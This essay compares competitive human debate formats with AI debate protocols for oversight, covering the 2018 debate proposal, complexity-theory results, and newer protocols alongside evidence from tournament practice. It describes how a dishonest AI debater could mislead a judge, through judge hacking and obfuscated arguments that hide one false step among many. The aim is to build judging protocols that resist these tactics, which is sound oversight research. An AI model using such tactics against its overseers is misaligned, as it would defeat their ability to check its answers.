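# Whether human debate formats and skills carry over to AI debate protocols for oversight

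## How a competitive debate round and an AI debate protocol work

AI debate is a protocol in which AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model. The judge's verdict helps to evaluate an answer or to train the debaters. Researchers study AI debate as a method of oversight, a way to check the work of AI systems on questions that human overseers cannot settle alone. Competitive debate is much older and has a similar structure. Students argue for and against a set proposition in timed speeches, and a judge names the winner. School and university leagues have spent decades adjusting the rules, partly to stop debaters from winning by means the leagues consider unfair.

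Many leagues expect debaters to make no new arguments in the last speeches of a round. Without this rule, a debater could gain by holding back a strong point until the opponent has little or no time to answer it. An AI debater rewarded for winning has the same incentive. Whether AI debate should adopt this rule, or cross-examination, assigned sides and panels of judges, depends on what each convention does in competitive debate.

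### A policy debate round

In American policy debate, two teams of two argue over a resolution that calls for government action. The 2024–25 resolution was that the US federal government should significantly strengthen its protection of domestic intellectual property. The affirmative team proposes a specific plan under the resolution, and the negative team opposes it. The order of speeches is the same in schools and colleges, but the lengths differ. The school times below come from the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2026), and the college times from the National Debate Tournament's *Standing Rules* (2026).

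| Speech | School (minutes) | College (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| First affirmative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| Negative questions the speaker | 3 | 3 |
| First negative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| Affirmative questions the speaker | 3 | 3 |
| Second affirmative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| Negative questions the speaker | 3 | 3 |
| Second negative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| Affirmative questions the speaker | 3 | 3 |
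| First negative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| First affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| Second negative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| Second affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |

Each team also has a pool of preparation time, eight minutes in schools and ten in colleges. Some debaters speak very fast to fit more arguments into the time limits, a practice known as spreading.

A constructive is an opening speech in which a side sets out its case. The University Interscholastic League, which runs school contests in Texas, gives an example in its 2024–25 handbook. The affirmative argues that oil spills are destroying the environment and that all tankers should have double hulls. The negative can reply that a double hull would not have prevented the spill in most accidents, or that double hulls cause as many problems as they address. The negative can also present a disadvantage (a new harm the plan would cause) or a counterplan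 (a rival proposal). In the second pair of constructives, each side answers the other and develops its own points.

Cross-examination, in which one debater questions the other, follows each constructive. Under the Texas rules, the questioner may only ask questions, not comment on the answers. The aim is to clarify the case, expose inconsistencies and obtain admissions that help later. According to the handbook, debaters must bring up an admission in a speech if they want the judge to credit it.

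The rebuttals are shorter speeches that answer arguments already made. The affirmative opens the constructives but the negative opens the rebuttals, so the affirmative has both the first and the last speech of the round. In return, the negative has its second constructive and first rebuttal with only a cross-examination between them, for a total of 13 minutes of speaking in a school round. The next affirmative speaker has five minutes to reply, and the Texas handbook calls that reply arguably the most important speech in the debate.

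The side that speaks last has an advantage, called the last-mover advantage, because its opponent can no longer reply. The restriction on new arguments in rebuttals limits this advantage. In *New Arguments in Rebuttals*, Schumacher explains the reasoning for NCFCA, an American league for school-age debaters. If the negative has argued three disadvantages in its constructives, it should not add a fourth in a rebuttal, because the affirmative can no longer ask questions about it, has very little time to respond and has usually planned its remaining speeches already. However, NCFCA tells its judges that rebuttals may include new examples, analysis and evidence for lines of argument that a side has already introduced.

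The restriction also needs an exception, because the second negative constructive can contain new arguments and the affirmative has no constructive left to answer them in. The *Lincoln-Douglas Judging Instructions*, a tournament guide that also covers policy debate, therefore let the affirmative respond to those arguments with new ones in its first rebuttal.

The ban on new arguments is less formal than outsiders might expect. The National Speech & Debate Association's event rules for policy debate fix the speeches and times but don't ban new arguments. The Texas league puts the ban in a code of ethics, which also discourages debaters from withholding information to gain a strategic advantage. NCFCA has no such rule and instead trains its judges to disregard new lines of argument, partly because, as Schumacher writes, the league could not enforce a rule fairly or in time. In practice, the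 restriction depends on how well the judge applies it. An AI debate protocol with the same restriction would need a judge able to tell a new argument from new support for an old one.

Each team argues both sides over the course of a tournament, whatever its members believe. At the college championship, a coin flip often settles the sides in the elimination rounds. One judge or a panel decides who wins. Every ballot at that championship must name exactly one winner, and elimination rounds there have panels of at least five judges.

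Two other formats make some of these choices differently. Lincoln-Douglas debate sets one student against another on a question of values. The affirmative speaks for six, four and three minutes and the negative for seven and six, so each has 13 minutes, and again the affirmative speaks first and last. British Parliamentary debate has four teams of two, two teams on each side, and judges rank all four. Each of the eight speakers has seven minutes. Opponents may offer short interjections, called points of information, instead of cross-examining, and teams learn the topic only 15 minutes before they start. The opposition speaks last. The World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) forbids the final opposition speaker to add new arguments, and acknowledges that such arguments could often be very persuasive without the rule.

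### The 2018 proposal for AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, set out the basic AI protocol to address a problem in training. A person can show a model how to do some tasks, such as picking up a block. A person cannot perform other tasks, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise a good attempt. For some tasks a person can do neither, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to find. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its claim may be wrong, and the person may need help to see that too. In debate, the AI systems continue this exchange until they reach something the person can judge.

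The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two AI debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The debaters receive opposite rewards: what one gains, the other loses. Each therefore tries to maximise its probability of winning.

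The judge follows a plain instruction, for which the paper suggests "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The paper's example is a question about where to go on vacation. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer in turn. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect to change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched to Hawaii after Bob's first answer, she should have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

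A policy debater would have listed several reasons for Alaska in the opening speech, but Irving and colleagues want a debate to follow one line of argument. The full case for an answer is an argument tree, in which a claim is broken into sub-claims, and those are broken down further until each piece is small enough to check. The tree may be far too large for a judge to read, so the debaters use recursion, moving to one disputed sub-claim and letting the result there decide the whole debate. Irving and colleagues draw on complexity theory to argue that one path through the tree can be enough if both debaters play perfectly.

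The protocol is mainly a training method. In self-play, one model plays both sides and learns from its wins and losses, much as game-playing programs learned Go. Go also shows why a weak judge might suffice. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can count the score after two champions have finished the game. Human verdicts are expensive, so the paper suggests training another model to predict them and using it to judge most debates. After training, the developers can skip the debate, ask the model a question and take the answer it gives in the second step. A tournament has no equivalent, because students attend in order to debate.

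### Why honesty might win

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, and a single fact that does not fit is enough to refute it. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, illustrates this with a game between people. Two players see a photograph that the judge cannot. The honest player describes a small rectangle with a cat's green eye at its centre. The liar, who maintains that the animal is a dog, calls the green spot a blade of grass. The honest player answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and the honest player reveals it. The honest player tended to win in informal play at OpenAI, although the organisers usually slowed the judge's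 questions to give the liar time to invent details.

If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues expect both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the game's Nash equilibria, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. They also hope that self-play can find such an equilibrium and stay there. They treat the claim as an empirical question and say it may hold in some settings and fail in others.

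"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which two AI debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that served as judge. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The design relies on information asymmetry, since the debaters can see material that the judge cannot. It also makes the honest debater's task easier than it would be in ordinary language, because the opponent can reveal only genuine pixels but could make false statements in words.

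OpenAI acknowledges that self-play might not find the best strategies, and that people might misjudge even the simplest disputed fact or believe whatever they want. A debater trained on verdicts from such judges could learn judge hacking, which is winning by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right.

Experiments on debate usually use consultancy as a baseline, in which one adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong and nobody argues against it. If judges do no better with debate than with consultancy, the opposing debater has added nothing. In some debate protocols, the debaters take simultaneous turns, so neither sees the other's statement for that round before writing its own, which removes part of the last-mover advantage. In proposer-and-critic designs, one side offers an answer and the other assesses or attacks it. The sides in policy debate are similarly unequal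 under one traditional judging standard, which requires the affirmative to establish five separate points about its plan and lets the negative win by defeating any one of them.

### Matching the conventions

The largest difference is that a competition verdict rewards the better performance, whereas an oversight verdict needs to identify the right answer. Good reasons do help to win debates, and the World Universities Debating Championships tie persuasiveness to plausible reasons rather than to style alone. But a team can win as the affirmative in the morning and as the negative in the afternoon by debating well both times. If a judge in AI debate endorsed both a claim and its opposite, the overseer could not rely on either verdict. The National Debate Tournament settles a ballot by coin toss if the judge misses the deadline. This is acceptable in a tournament, which ranks teams over many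 rounds, but a coin toss would give an overseer no information about which answer is right.

The same difference complicates the restriction on new arguments. A competition judge can ignore a late argument, even if it is true and decisive, because the aim is to be fair to the opponent. But an overseer who ignores a true and decisive objection may approve a wrong answer.

| Competitive debate | AI debate | Where the purposes differ |
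|---|---|---|
| Speech time | Word limit on each statement | Speech times keep the contest equal and on schedule. Word limits keep the argument short enough for the judge to check. |
| Assigned side | Answer that the debater chooses or the experimenter assigns | Switching sides makes a tournament fair. Oversight needs the correct answer to win whoever defends it. |
| Constructives, then rebuttals | Alternating or simultaneous statements | A constructive shows a side's whole case. The 2018 protocol looks for one disputed point that can decide the question. |
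| Cross-examination | Questions to the opponent, or in one version to separate copies of it | Students seek admissions to use in later speeches. An overseer wants the answers to expose errors. |
| No new arguments in rebuttals | A limit in the protocol or an instruction to the judge | Competition protects the opponent's chance to reply. Oversight must also avoid losing true objections. |
| Panel of judges | Several verdicts sampled from a judge model | A panel combines the views of different people. Samples from one model may all contain the same error. |
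| Ballot for the winner | Reward for winning | A ballot decides who advances. A reward changes how the model argues next time, so a judge's mistakes can become habits. |

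## Theory: full speeches compared with one path through an argument

The main theoretical objection to copying long constructive speeches is that the argument tree behind an answer is usually too large to state in full. If each claim has ten possible replies, a tree six exchanges deep has a million branches.

Irving and colleagues instead propose following a single path through the tree of arguments. This path can stand in for the whole tree because strong opponents each pick the best move available, so their choices are evidence about the branches they left out. On this view, most long arguments are long because they cover many separate sub-arguments, and a debater who reads out all of them uses up the judge's attention on points that would not change the result. Former competitors raised this objection in a 2026 exchange about AI debate protocols.

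### Halving a long computation

Suppose Alice runs a program for 1,048,576 steps and reports its final state, and Bob says the report is wrong. Reading the computation aloud at one step per second would take about 12 days, while a constructive speech in a school debate lasts eight minutes.

Irving and colleagues describe a shorter way to settle the dispute:

1. Alice states what the program's state was at the midpoint, after 524,288 steps.
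2. Bob says which half contains the error. If Alice's midpoint is wrong, the error is in the first half. If the midpoint is right, the error must be in the second half.
3. Alice states the midpoint of the disputed half, and Bob chooses again.

After ten rounds, 1,024 steps are still in dispute, and after 20 rounds only one is. By then Alice has committed to a state before that step and a state after it, and the judge applies the program's rule once to check whether the second follows from the first. Forty rounds in total would be enough for a computation of about a trillion steps.

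The same method can settle how many prime numbers lie below some very large limit. Alice gives a count for the whole range and for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. The judge only has to add two numbers in each round and test a single number for primality at the end. For simulations, the method works only if the process is deterministic, because a program that makes random choices has no single correct midpoint for Alice to report.

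### What each number of turns can settle

Irving and colleagues generalize the argument using complexity theory, which sorts questions by the resources needed to answer them. A complexity class is a set of questions that a given kind of procedure can answer. A procedure is usually considered practical if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question 100 symbols long, a procedure whose step count is the cube of the length needs a million steps, while one whose step count doubles with every extra symbol needs about 10<sup>30</sup>.

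In this model, the judge is a polynomial-time procedure that answers yes or no, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. The questions the judge can answer alone form the class P.

If one debater may make one statement, the judge can settle any question in NP, the class of questions for which a "yes" has a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a number has a factor below some limit. Finding the factor may be very hard, but the judge can check a stated factor with one division. If the judge may also use random numbers, and so has a small chance of error, the class is MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, where Merlin is the powerful speaker and Arthur is the judge.

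A second debater helps because many answers have no short proof of this kind. Alaska is the best place for a vacation only if no other destination is better, so Alice cannot prove that it is by naming one fact. But if a better destination exists, Bob can name it. Alice wins if she has a statement *x* that the judge accepts whatever reply *y* Bob makes. In symbols, where *H* is the judge and *q* the question, this is ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1. Questions of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes in which each further turn adds a level.

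| What the judge receives | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| Nothing | P |
| One statement | NP, or MA if the judge may use randomness |
| A statement and a reply | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| A fixed number of alternating turns, *n* | Level *n* of the polynomial hierarchy |
| A number of turns that grows polynomially with the question | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time. Perfect play in Go with a turn limit is one example. Complexity theorists generally believe that each row of the table covers more questions than the row above it. Irving and colleagues present the classes as an analogy and do not expect real models to reach all of PSPACE.

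The table also makes the objection to constructives more precise. A policy round has eight speeches, but two negative speeches come back to back, which leaves seven alternating turns if we ignore cross-examination. In the model, a debate with seven turns reaches the seventh level of the hierarchy. Reaching a higher level would take more turns rather than longer speeches, because the model already allows each statement to be as long as a polynomial-time judge can read.

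### Two rivals who each state a full case

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reported on experiments with human debaters at OpenAI. A reader responded with a proposal that resembles a competitive round. The debaters would first write detailed arguments in language the judge understands, and read each other's. During the debate, each could quote short passages from the opponent's text. The honest debater would look for a contradiction or an unsupported statement, and the opponent would have to answer with the sentences that support it.

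Barnes replied that this works only when the whole argument is short enough for the debaters to write down. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the method gives MA, not the PSPACE that researchers had hoped for.

MA has only one speaker. The class S<sub>2</sub>P matches a debate in which two rivals each give a full speech. Fortnow (2002) explains it in *Complexity Class of the Week* with two opposing lawyers who each submit a written argument to a judge without seeing the other's. A question belongs to the class if the lawyer on the correct side always has an argument that convinces the judge, whatever the other lawyer has written.

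S<sub>2</sub>P contains NP, because the judge can ignore one of the lawyers. It also contains MA, so MA understates what two full speeches can settle when the speakers have unlimited computing power. The objection to full speeches still holds, because S<sub>2</sub>P lies within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Letting the debaters read and quote each other, as the reader suggested, adds a few turns and perhaps a few levels, but it reaches PSPACE only if the number of turns grows with the size of the question.

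Moreover, Barnes was describing debaters with limited computing power. A polynomial-time judge could in principle do anything that such a rival does, so the rival saves the judge much work but doesn't extend the range of questions the judge can answer. MA is therefore a reasonable description of that case.

These classes describe which side has a winning speech, but finding that speech is a separate problem. Fortnow's *Search versus Decision for S2P* (2025) showed that finding it is as hard as any search problem that always has a solution and whose solutions a judge could check with instant answers to NP questions. A debater with unlimited computing power can still find the winning speech, but a real model may not.

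### Obfuscated arguments

The halving method has the same weakness. It works only if Bob knows which half contains the error. If Alice's computation contains a single wrong step and Bob has to guess in each of the 20 rounds, his chance of reaching that step is one in 1,048,576.

Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters can create this situation on purpose, with what they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument is large, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

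Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number constructed so that its factors are very hard to find. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which shows that the number is not prime, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims both that there is no factor below X and that there is no factor above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor RSA-2048.

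The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that one of its steps must be wrong but that it is hard to say which. When the judge checks steps at random, every step of the honest proof turns out to be correct, and so does almost every step of the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano accept that the honest debater could probably win this dispute by explaining that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They could not find a similar difference in the physics questions they studied.

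They also give a general recipe. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She chooses another claim, A, that is as likely to be true as false, and argues:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these statements is false. If A is false, the first statement is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. Alice can split each statement again in the same way, using a new claim that is also as likely to be true as false, which gives four statements, one of them false. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are 1,048,576 statements, of which only one is false, and neither debater knows which one.

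More errors would help Bob, but not always enough. Barnes and Christiano (2020) pointed out in *Writeup*, an earlier account of their work, that each random choice between two halves discards about half of the remaining errors. If Alice's million steps contain 1,024 evenly spread errors, ten guesses leave about one error in the disputed stretch, and Bob then has to guess correctly ten more times.

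Barnes and Christiano had previously extended debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, by adding cross-examination, but that result also assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. They concluded in *Debate update* that debate can establish only arguments that are either small enough for a debater to search completely or robust enough that they fail only if they contain many errors. Later protocols have developed both possibilities.

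### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid obfuscation is to give up recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024; first published in 2023) takes this approach. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge must work efficiently.

In the basic protocol, Alice writes out every step of the computation. Bob checks the steps and names one he says is wrong, along with the earlier steps it depends on. The judge reads only those steps. If the computation takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, which is little more than it takes to solve the problem. The number of human judgements stays constant however large *T* is. The honest debater can win even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

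This protocol is the closest of the theoretical ones to a competitive constructive, because Alice states the whole case. It differs in the reply, which is a single reference, and in the judge's job. A tournament judge has to follow every speech, so a longer case takes more of the judge's attention, and spreading makes this worse. In this protocol, a longer case takes more of the debaters' time but almost no more of the judge's. In the paper's example, a model drafts a legal contract, and a human rater would see a small, fixed number of sentences however long the contract is.

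Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for sentences that people may judge differently. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one study because of a flaw in its method. She has to state how likely a human rater is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If Bob objects, a sample of raters considers only that study. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

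This version works well only if small errors in such estimates have little effect on the final answer. That is true when the answer is an average, but not when it depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, because a single mistaken answer reverses the result. The more sensitive the conclusion is to these errors, the more human judgements the protocol needs.

The drawback of the whole approach is that it requires a complete argument, at a length the debaters can manage, with parts that people can each check. For a large change to a program, the coding model would have to document why every piece of the code works, whereas in a recursive debate it could explain only the part in dispute.

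In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. They represent a computation as a circuit of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the address of one he says is wrong.

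For a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, the address is 20 bits long. The judge reads 23 bits: the address, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. In general, the judge reads at most log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits, where *s* is the number of gates. Bob makes the 20 binary choices in the address all at once, because Alice has already written everything down, while the halving method spreads them over 20 rounds.

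Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the method to the judge's own reasoning. Alice writes out how the judge would evaluate an ordinary debate, and Bob points to an error in her account. With this step, the judge can settle any question that debate can settle efficiently by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every part of the question, the judge can't do much better than this, even by making random choices.

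The result covers only reading, not writing or searching. It assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper lists limited debaters as an open problem. This assumption hardly matters in the example above, because Bob can recompute a million gates one by one, but it matters when the computation is too long for either debater to write out.

### Arguments that survive small errors

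*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps recursion but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a sub-claim whose estimate she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. Human judgement settles the last round.

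Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and his estimate for it is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more sub-claims in the next round, his error falls to about one point. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's errors, so she gains very little from obfuscation. Bob wins under this protocol if neither debater can find the flaw, whereas in the original protocol he lost if he couldn't find it.

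But an honest Alice now has a harder task, because Bob can also assign low probabilities to true sub-claims. The protocol guarantees that she can win if she can answer every sub-claim she introduces and her argument is stable. Stability means that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims cause only small changes in the probability of the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. A revision in July 2026 corrected this definition after three of the researchers found an error in the main theorem.

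If a true claim has no stable argument, Alice loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake because the judge cannot distinguish a true but delicate argument from an obfuscated one. The protocol also requires Bob's strategy to adapt to Alice's, and its guarantee holds only on average over many questions. The computation Bob needs rises steeply with the number of sub-claims in each round, and the proof allows for a factor of about a billion when there are ten.

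The newest protocol removes several of these limits for the same kind of argument. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate it with a claim that is true if most of the papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false statement, even if he doesn't know in advance where the false statements are.

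If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let him object that the argument is too sensitive. Alice then loses at once, even if she was right about every paper.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number, also called ρ, which is about 4 for the 66-paper claim and 50 for the 50-paper claim. If the debate goes *d* levels deep, a single run has at least a 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> chance of exposing a false answer. With three levels of 99 sub-claims each, the full tree has 970,299 end points. If ρ is 4 at every level, each run has at least a 1-in-64 chance of exposing the error, and about 190 runs raise that minimum to 95%.

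They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that the debaters can consult but not look inside. Bob and the judge together need a number of checks on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. In the halving example, a computation is correct only if both of its halves are correct, so ρ is 2 at each of the 20 levels, and the number of checks is on the order of 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576. Halving therefore saves nothing over checking every step when Bob cannot tell which half is wrong. Bob still has to make those checks in doubly-efficient debate, although the judge does not.

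Some conventions in competitive debate produce the same fragile structure. The traditional standard requires the affirmative to establish five separate points, and the affirmative loses if any one of them fails, which gives a ρ of 5. These AI debate protocols instead reward a case that could lose some of its evidence and still stand.

A second debater may not be necessary if a conclusion is robust enough. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models of equal ability, proper incentives for both, and at least one that tells the truth. They construct proofs in which a single model answers the judge's questions. One of their methods applies when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements were wrong. If that share is 1%, the judge must check some multiple of 100 judgements, however long the computation is. The method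 assumes that the model cannot break certain cryptographic tools. Earlier work has shown that no such single-model method exists for computations that depend on every judgement being right.

### Arguments short enough to state

The case against full speeches applies mainly to large questions. It is much weaker when the whole argument fits on a few pages. Alice can write the argument out, Bob can examine every line, and the judge can read the disputed passage or all of it. The debaters don't need to choose one path, and the argument doesn't have to be stable, because Bob can search all of it for the flaw. Barnes called the proposal for full written arguments a good suggestion and said it was close to how debate would probably run in practice.

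The theory does not establish how many important questions are of this kind. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts are often justifiably 90% confident in an answer even though they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. Part of an expert's confidence comes from experience with similar problems, and the concepts that keep the expert's argument short may each need a long justification for the judge. An argument that takes two pages between experts could take hundreds when a debater has to defend it.

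## Observation: what competition has done to human formats and judging

The theoretical protocols assume capable debaters and a judge who makes few mistakes. Competitive debate is a long natural experiment in what happens when real people fill both roles and debaters are rewarded for persuading judges. Leagues set the rules, students practise for years to win under them, and coaches teach whatever has worked.

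The evidence from competitive debate is messy because nobody assigned rules to leagues at random, and the formats differ in several ways at once. Much of the record consists of recollections and complaints from coaches and former competitors. There are better data on how much judges disagree and on how arguing a side changes a debater's beliefs.

### Spreading and unanswered arguments

Complaints about fast speech are older than modern policy debate. The debate blog The 3NR (2020) points to a 1918 article in which Chas F. Lindsley of the University of Minnesota made many of them. Spreading in its present form dates from the 1960s. Justin Eckstein, a former director of debate at the University of Denver, writes in Sounding Out!'s *Easy Listening* (2012) that some people credit a University of Houston team, but that one of its members said the practice was a couple of years older.

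Adults normally speak English at 120 to 150 words per minute, according to Macmillan's *Adjust Your Speaking Rate*. Eckstein puts the limit for passive comprehension at about 210 words per minute and the speed of the fastest debaters at 400. A nine-minute college constructive speech therefore holds 1,350 words at the top of the normal range and 3,600 at the fastest debaters' speed.

Debaters gain from speaking fast because speeches have time limits and an argument that the opponent fails to answer counts as true, a convention known as the burden of rejoinder. Suppose the negative team in a school round spends its 13 consecutive minutes on 26 arguments, at 30 seconds each. The next affirmative speaker has five minutes, or less than 12 seconds per argument, and must speak faster, answer badly or leave something out. The same conventions also favour many short arguments over a few developed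 ones, because each extra argument is another chance for the opponent to miss something.

Eckstein's example is the 2012 final of the National Debate Tournament, on American support for democracy in the Middle East. In one speech, the negative made a procedural objection and two philosophical objections, proposed two counterplans, and answered the affirmative's case directly. One of its arguments was that the affirmative's plan would use up political capital that President Obama needed to pass legislation on Jackson-Vanik, a Cold War restriction on trade with Russia, and that the eventual result would be nuclear war. If the affirmative had not replied, the judges would have had to treat nuclear war as a consequence of the plan. If the affirmative had replied that Obama had no political capital to lose, and the negative had missed that reply, the whole argument would have failed.

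A chain of this kind benefits greatly when an opponent leaves its steps unanswered. If it has five independent steps, each as likely to be true as false, the conclusion has a one-in-32 chance of being true, but a judge who accepts every unanswered step treats the conclusion as certain. This helps to explain why debaters build long chains with catastrophic endings. Eckstein, an experienced coach, argues that debaters also come to value evidence by how much it helps them win, because nobody has time to check whether each source is credible. This is his interpretation, and he doesn't measure the effect.

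The evidence is firmer that outsiders can no longer follow the rounds. The American Forensic Association, which took over sponsorship of the national championship in the 1960s, used to publish a transcript of each final. It stopped after 1985 because the work had become too difficult. An attempt to revive the transcripts in 1988 lasted only a few years because almost nobody could decipher the tapes, according to the National Debate Tournament's *NDT Book 2020* (2020). Debaters now work from electronic copies of the speeches, which makes a round easier to check afterwards but no shorter. *Understanding the Spread*, by the blogger ratblurt959, quotes a drill from an Atlanta debate programme in which students practise reading words aloud without understanding them, because this is faster.

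New formats have not reliably slowed debaters down. Lincoln-Douglas became a national high-school event in 1979 and was supposed to have its own style. Coaches discouraged speed at first, but debaters found that making five or six main points instead of the usual three gave an opponent more to answer. Organisers introduced another format, Public Forum, in the early 2000s to slow speakers down, but spreading was still the norm in Lincoln-Douglas in 2018, according to Wikipedia's *Spreading (debate)*. Lincoln-Douglas had a different kind of topic and fewer speakers than policy debate, but it kept the timed speeches and the penalty for leaving an argument unanswered.

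### Disputes about the rules and the topic

A team can also win without discussing whether the resolution is true. If the negative persuades the judge that the affirmative's plan falls outside the resolution, it doesn't need to show that the plan is bad. Arguments about how a round should work are attractive partly because a team can reuse an objection to an opponent's whole approach for an entire season, while research on one plan is useful only against that plan.

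In the 2025 national final, Kansas proposed a carbon tax of at least $190, doubling every year, on emissions from private jets, superyachts, extra homes and frequent business flights. According to the National Debate Tournament's *NDT Alumni News for 2025* (2025), Binghamton rejected Kansas's model of debate, which relied on empirical evidence and policy analysis, and said it did not teach skills useful elsewhere. Binghamton won, and KU Debate's *Facts and Statistics* lists Kansas as the runner-up. The judges' decision shows very little about whether the tax would work.

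Not all such arguments are tricks. According to the National Debate Tournament's history, college debate in the 2010s sometimes felt like two parallel activities, one about traditional policy questions and the other about identity, political engagement and challenges to policy analysis itself. The history also suggests that this shift may have helped more women, particularly women of colour, to succeed. For competitors who think debate should examine its own institutions, these arguments are the substance of the round. But an overseer who needs to know whether a computer program is safe has a narrower purpose, and a debate about the procedure would not answer that question.

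Affirmative teams can also avoid the intended question by defining its terms in their own favour. The National Speech & Debate Association's *WS Norms 2024* (2024), written for the World Schools format, call for definitions that an average voter would expect and that allow a fair debate. They also let the opposition challenge or broaden a definition. These norms give the judge a standard for settling disputes over definitions, but the disputes still take time away from the topic.

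Ethan Elasky, a former Lincoln-Douglas competitor who now works on AI debate, takes a harsher view in a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026). He says that only three rules survive in policy and Lincoln-Douglas debate: there are two sides, the speeches have set lengths, and organisers announce the resolution in advance. He adds that often nobody debates the resolution.

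### Stock phrases and late arguments

The evidence for two other adaptations is anecdotal. David Africa, who has won and judged at major parliamentary tournaments, says in the same exchange that debaters misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward those phrases. A structural reason should identify a lasting cause, such as an institution's incentives. Strong speakers give reasons like this, so judges may come to associate the phrase with strong speaking. Other debaters can then copy the phrase without the reasoning.

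Elasky says that debaters also hold back arguments for the last speech. Even when the rules ban new arguments in rebuttals, debaters have an incentive to wait for the last speech that allows new arguments, which in policy debate is the second negative constructive.

### Lay judges and expert judges

Debaters adapt to whoever is judging. A former competitor, commenting on Eckstein's essay, remembered speaking more slowly at local tournaments, where parents judged. But a panel of former policy debaters can follow very fast speech and will notice every missed argument.

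Many American judges publish their preferences before a tournament, so debaters know how fast they may speak and which arguments the judge dislikes. Some tournaments also use mutual preference judging, in which teams rank the available judges and the organisers look for ones that both teams rate highly. This saves debaters from guessing what a stranger wants, but it also lets them avoid judges who would penalise their style. Successful debaters often become judges too. According to the National Debate Tournament, critics say the system excludes some perspectives and protects policy teams from considering the wider implications of their arguments.

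Other organisers still ask judges to decide as outsiders would. In the rules for its 2026 series, the Reagan Foundation tells judges to act as the average American voter and to lower the scores of debaters who use debate terminology. WSDC, the world schools championships, asks judges to listen as an average, intelligent person would and to keep specialist knowledge out of the decision. Judges in world university debating act as the "ordinary intelligent voter", who is well informed and open to persuasion but lacks expert knowledge of the topic. According to WUDC (2023), the university championships had run for decades before organisers compiled a single authoritative manual for the 35th event.

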